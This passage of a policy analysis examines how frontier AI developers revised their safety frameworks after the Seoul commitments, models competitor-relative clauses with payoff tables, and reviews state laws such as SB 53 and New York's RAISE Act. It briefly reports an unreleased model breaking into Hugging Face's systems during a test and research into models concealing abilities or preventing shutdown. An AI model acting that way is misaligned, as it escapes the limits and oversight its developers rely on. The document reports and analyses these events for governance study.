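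Anthropic explained the change in public, as the Seoul text requires. Its main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do collectively. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

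In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described three practical difficulties. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

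The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason to drop the promise. Anthropic had been dealing with it by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, and it reported that the burden was reasonable. The RAND finding is a better reason, since a company that promises to meet an impossible standard has in effect promised to stop. But paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments calls for stopping when no safeguard is good enough. Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for revising a framework when it withdrew the most demanding promise in the text.

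Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

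The new policy also includes promises that no company had made in 2025. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential details, which is an improvement on the 2025 frameworks. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026, it reported having met two of them.

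OpenAI's April 2025 revision was more balanced. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would start studying whether models could conceal their abilities or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced reports on how the company designs its safeguards and checks that they work. A review on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, judged the biological and chemical thresholds stronger and the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged.

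OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and even a very capable model can be "medium" risk if its safeguards are strong.

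Meta's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is stricter than it first appears. Meta previously promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical level, and the instruction is now "Develop with Mitigations". But Meta may continue only if it has tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", which is close to the old condition. The critical level also covers more cases, because a model now reaches it if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. However, the table of thresholds is less strict, since it allows development whenever catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define.

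Meta also promised to assess the danger from models it uses internally. It called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That description is fair for the range of risks and the reporting, but less so for the decision to stop.

Google DeepMind now covers more risks but defines its limits less precisely, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a model had reached a limit. The company also no longer names the bodies that approve its plans, which makes it harder to tell who would be responsible for a bad decision.

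The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged all four companies more harshly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they concluded that each had weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts". This criticism fits Anthropic better than Meta. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, so a strict judgement is unsurprising.

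### Clauses that refer to competitors

OpenAI's competitor-relative clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic must publish how it compares with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve.

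Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. Suppose two companies each promise not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than 6 percentage points above the best model already available. They take turns releasing models, and each model adds 5 points to the last. After six releases the novice's chance has risen by 30 points, and neither company has broken its promise. A fixed baseline prevents this. Meta uses one in parts of its new framework, where it compares the cost of a cyberattack with what it would be without any frontier AI.

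Clauses that let a company match its rival's safeguards have a different effect, which Harstad's payoffs can illustrate. If b and c both equal 1, a firm that contributes x units of restraint loses x²/2 and gains 1 for each unit the other firm contributes. Firm A is willing to act alone, while firm B cares only about its own payoff.

| A's policy | A contributes | B contributes | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
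|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Fixed at 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −4.5 | 3 |
| Matches B, and B responds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matches B, and B does not respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A's level is fixed, B cannot influence it and contributes nothing. When A matches B and B knows it, A adds one unit for each unit B contributes. Each unit from A is worth 1 to B, so B increases its contribution until its loss from contributing one more unit is also 1, which happens at x = 1. The total is then 2. Matching therefore produces more restraint than a fixed level if A's fixed level would have been below 2, and less if it would have been above 2.

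But B may not respond, perhaps because it doubts that A would relax its safeguards, cannot see what A is doing, or places no value on A's restraint. Then B contributes nothing, and A does the same. The less willing firm sets the level for both, much as reluctant states did in the models that assumed identical policies. Competitor-relative clauses therefore bring back the pressure on careful companies to do less, which separate thresholds had removed. This pressure can also come from companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, which could lower the standards of the signatories.

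The case for these clauses is that a fixed threshold can penalise the company that keeps to it without making anyone safer. If two companies each serve half the market, and the careful one's model carries a risk of 1 and the careless one's a risk of 10, the average risk is 5.5. If the careful company then withdraws its model and only a fifth of its customers switch to the other, the average across the original market rises to 6. Under these assumptions, withdrawal raises the average risk whenever more than a tenth of the careful company's customers switch.

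This argument is weakest when a company cannot make its own model safe, which is the only situation in which a promise to stop applies. If the new model carried a risk of 8 instead of 1, releasing it would bring the average to 9, and withdrawing it would be worse only if more than four-fifths of the customers switched. The example leaves out Anthropic's other concern, that a company that falls behind can do less useful safety research and has less influence on governments. That concern could justify continuing even with a fairly dangerous model, but any ambitious company could make the same argument.

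Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement in the industry that AI development may need to slow, but that no company can realistically do so alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development.

Within three weeks, OpenAI had slowed down alone. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two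 weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computing.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as it kept to the safeguards in its own 186-page risk report. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold and described the stronger safeguards Astra would need for release.

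This is the best evidence that a threshold in a published framework can delay a real model, although the breach at Hugging Face probably contributed to the decision. It also shows that a leading company can tolerate a short pause by itself, but a delay of a few weeks does not show what a company would do if the safeguards took a year. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its framework just as the first model reached the top threshold. It had some reason to, because it had never settled what a Critical model required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong post, had pointed out the omission in 2025.

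Anthropic's policy also includes clauses that can require it to do more, depending on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses the lead. If there is strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has a close rival with poor safeguards, which is when the pressure to weaken its own safeguards would be greatest. This matters now because Anthropic stated in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. It would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised one.

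### The later summits

The summits that followed did little to deepen the pledge. In Paris in February 2025, the governments' closing statement merely noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits. It set no date for a second round of frameworks and assigned nobody to review the first.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These aims are useful but have little to do with thresholds for severe risk. Neither summit repealed the Seoul commitments, so Zhipu and Mistral still owe a framework, although no government is asking them for one.

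The Paris declaration of November 2026 returned to severe risks and was somewhat firmer than the Seoul text. But it still contained no shared risk thresholds, two and a half years after 27 nations agreed to develop them.

### From a pledge to a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 went further than any summit by making frameworks compulsory for large developers. It reflects the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims.

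Like the Seoul commitments, California's SB 53 became less demanding before it won acceptance. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares it with a stricter earlier bill, which would have required yearly independent audits and, before training began, the ability to shut a model down fully. Under that bill, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of a model's computing cost, or $50 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation and gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours.

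New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

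The audits are the clearest example of the rules becoming deeper, because they provide the outside check that the Seoul commitments lacked. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, at least one important company might not have signed the Seoul commitments if they had required audits, although a company may oppose a legal duty and still accept a voluntary one.

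These laws cover far fewer companies than the pledge. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the framework requirement applies only to large frontier developers. California uses the same revenue figure as New York. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published documents for the law, and Google and Meta almost certainly fall under it too, but a small start-up like Magic does not. IBM and Samsung have enough revenue, but the law also covers only developers that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and it is unclear whether either has. The laws therefore mainly bind companies that had already published a framework, and do little about the eight signatories that had not.

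The laws add a penalty for the companies they cover, but few substantive requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, objected that California did not require a company's protections to be reasonable. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed required both reasonable protections and that companies avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York's final law is closer to California's.

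A year after SB 53 passed, California could require a company to have a framework but had not settled how informative it must be. How useful the published frameworks become will depend partly on what the state decides. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting the law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the amount of detail a framework should contain as one of the main open questions, along with which companies the law should cover. They see the law chiefly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. They argue that it should not be the last word, and that the state needs more capacity to evaluate what companies report.

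The leading companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic addresses the legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

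This separation lets a company set itself an ambitious goal without risking a fine if it falls short. But it may also mean that the state can enforce only the least demanding promises. A company could weaken the voluntary policy that contains its thresholds for stopping without changing its legal document. For these companies, the law has deepened the duty to publish a framework, but the promise to stop remains voluntary.

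The Seoul commitments probably did not cause the laws. Anthropic credits voluntary policies like its own with informing the rules in California, New York and the EU, but its first policy came out eight months before the summit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the emerging consensus on regulation "a complex coevolution between governments and companies", which makes it hard to credit any single step. The timing also counts against a large role for Seoul. California legislators introduced SB 53's stricter predecessor in February 2024, three months before the summit, and that bill already required developers to have written safety protocols.

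The Seoul commitments may have made SB 53's framework requirement easier to pass. When California's legislature debated the bill in 2025, twelve companies had already published frameworks, so opponents could hardly claim that writing one was impractical. Companies had written some of these frameworks at least partly because of the pledge. Meta wrote its first "in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Legislators also changed the bill's wording from "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks", which was closer to what companies were by then calling their own policies.
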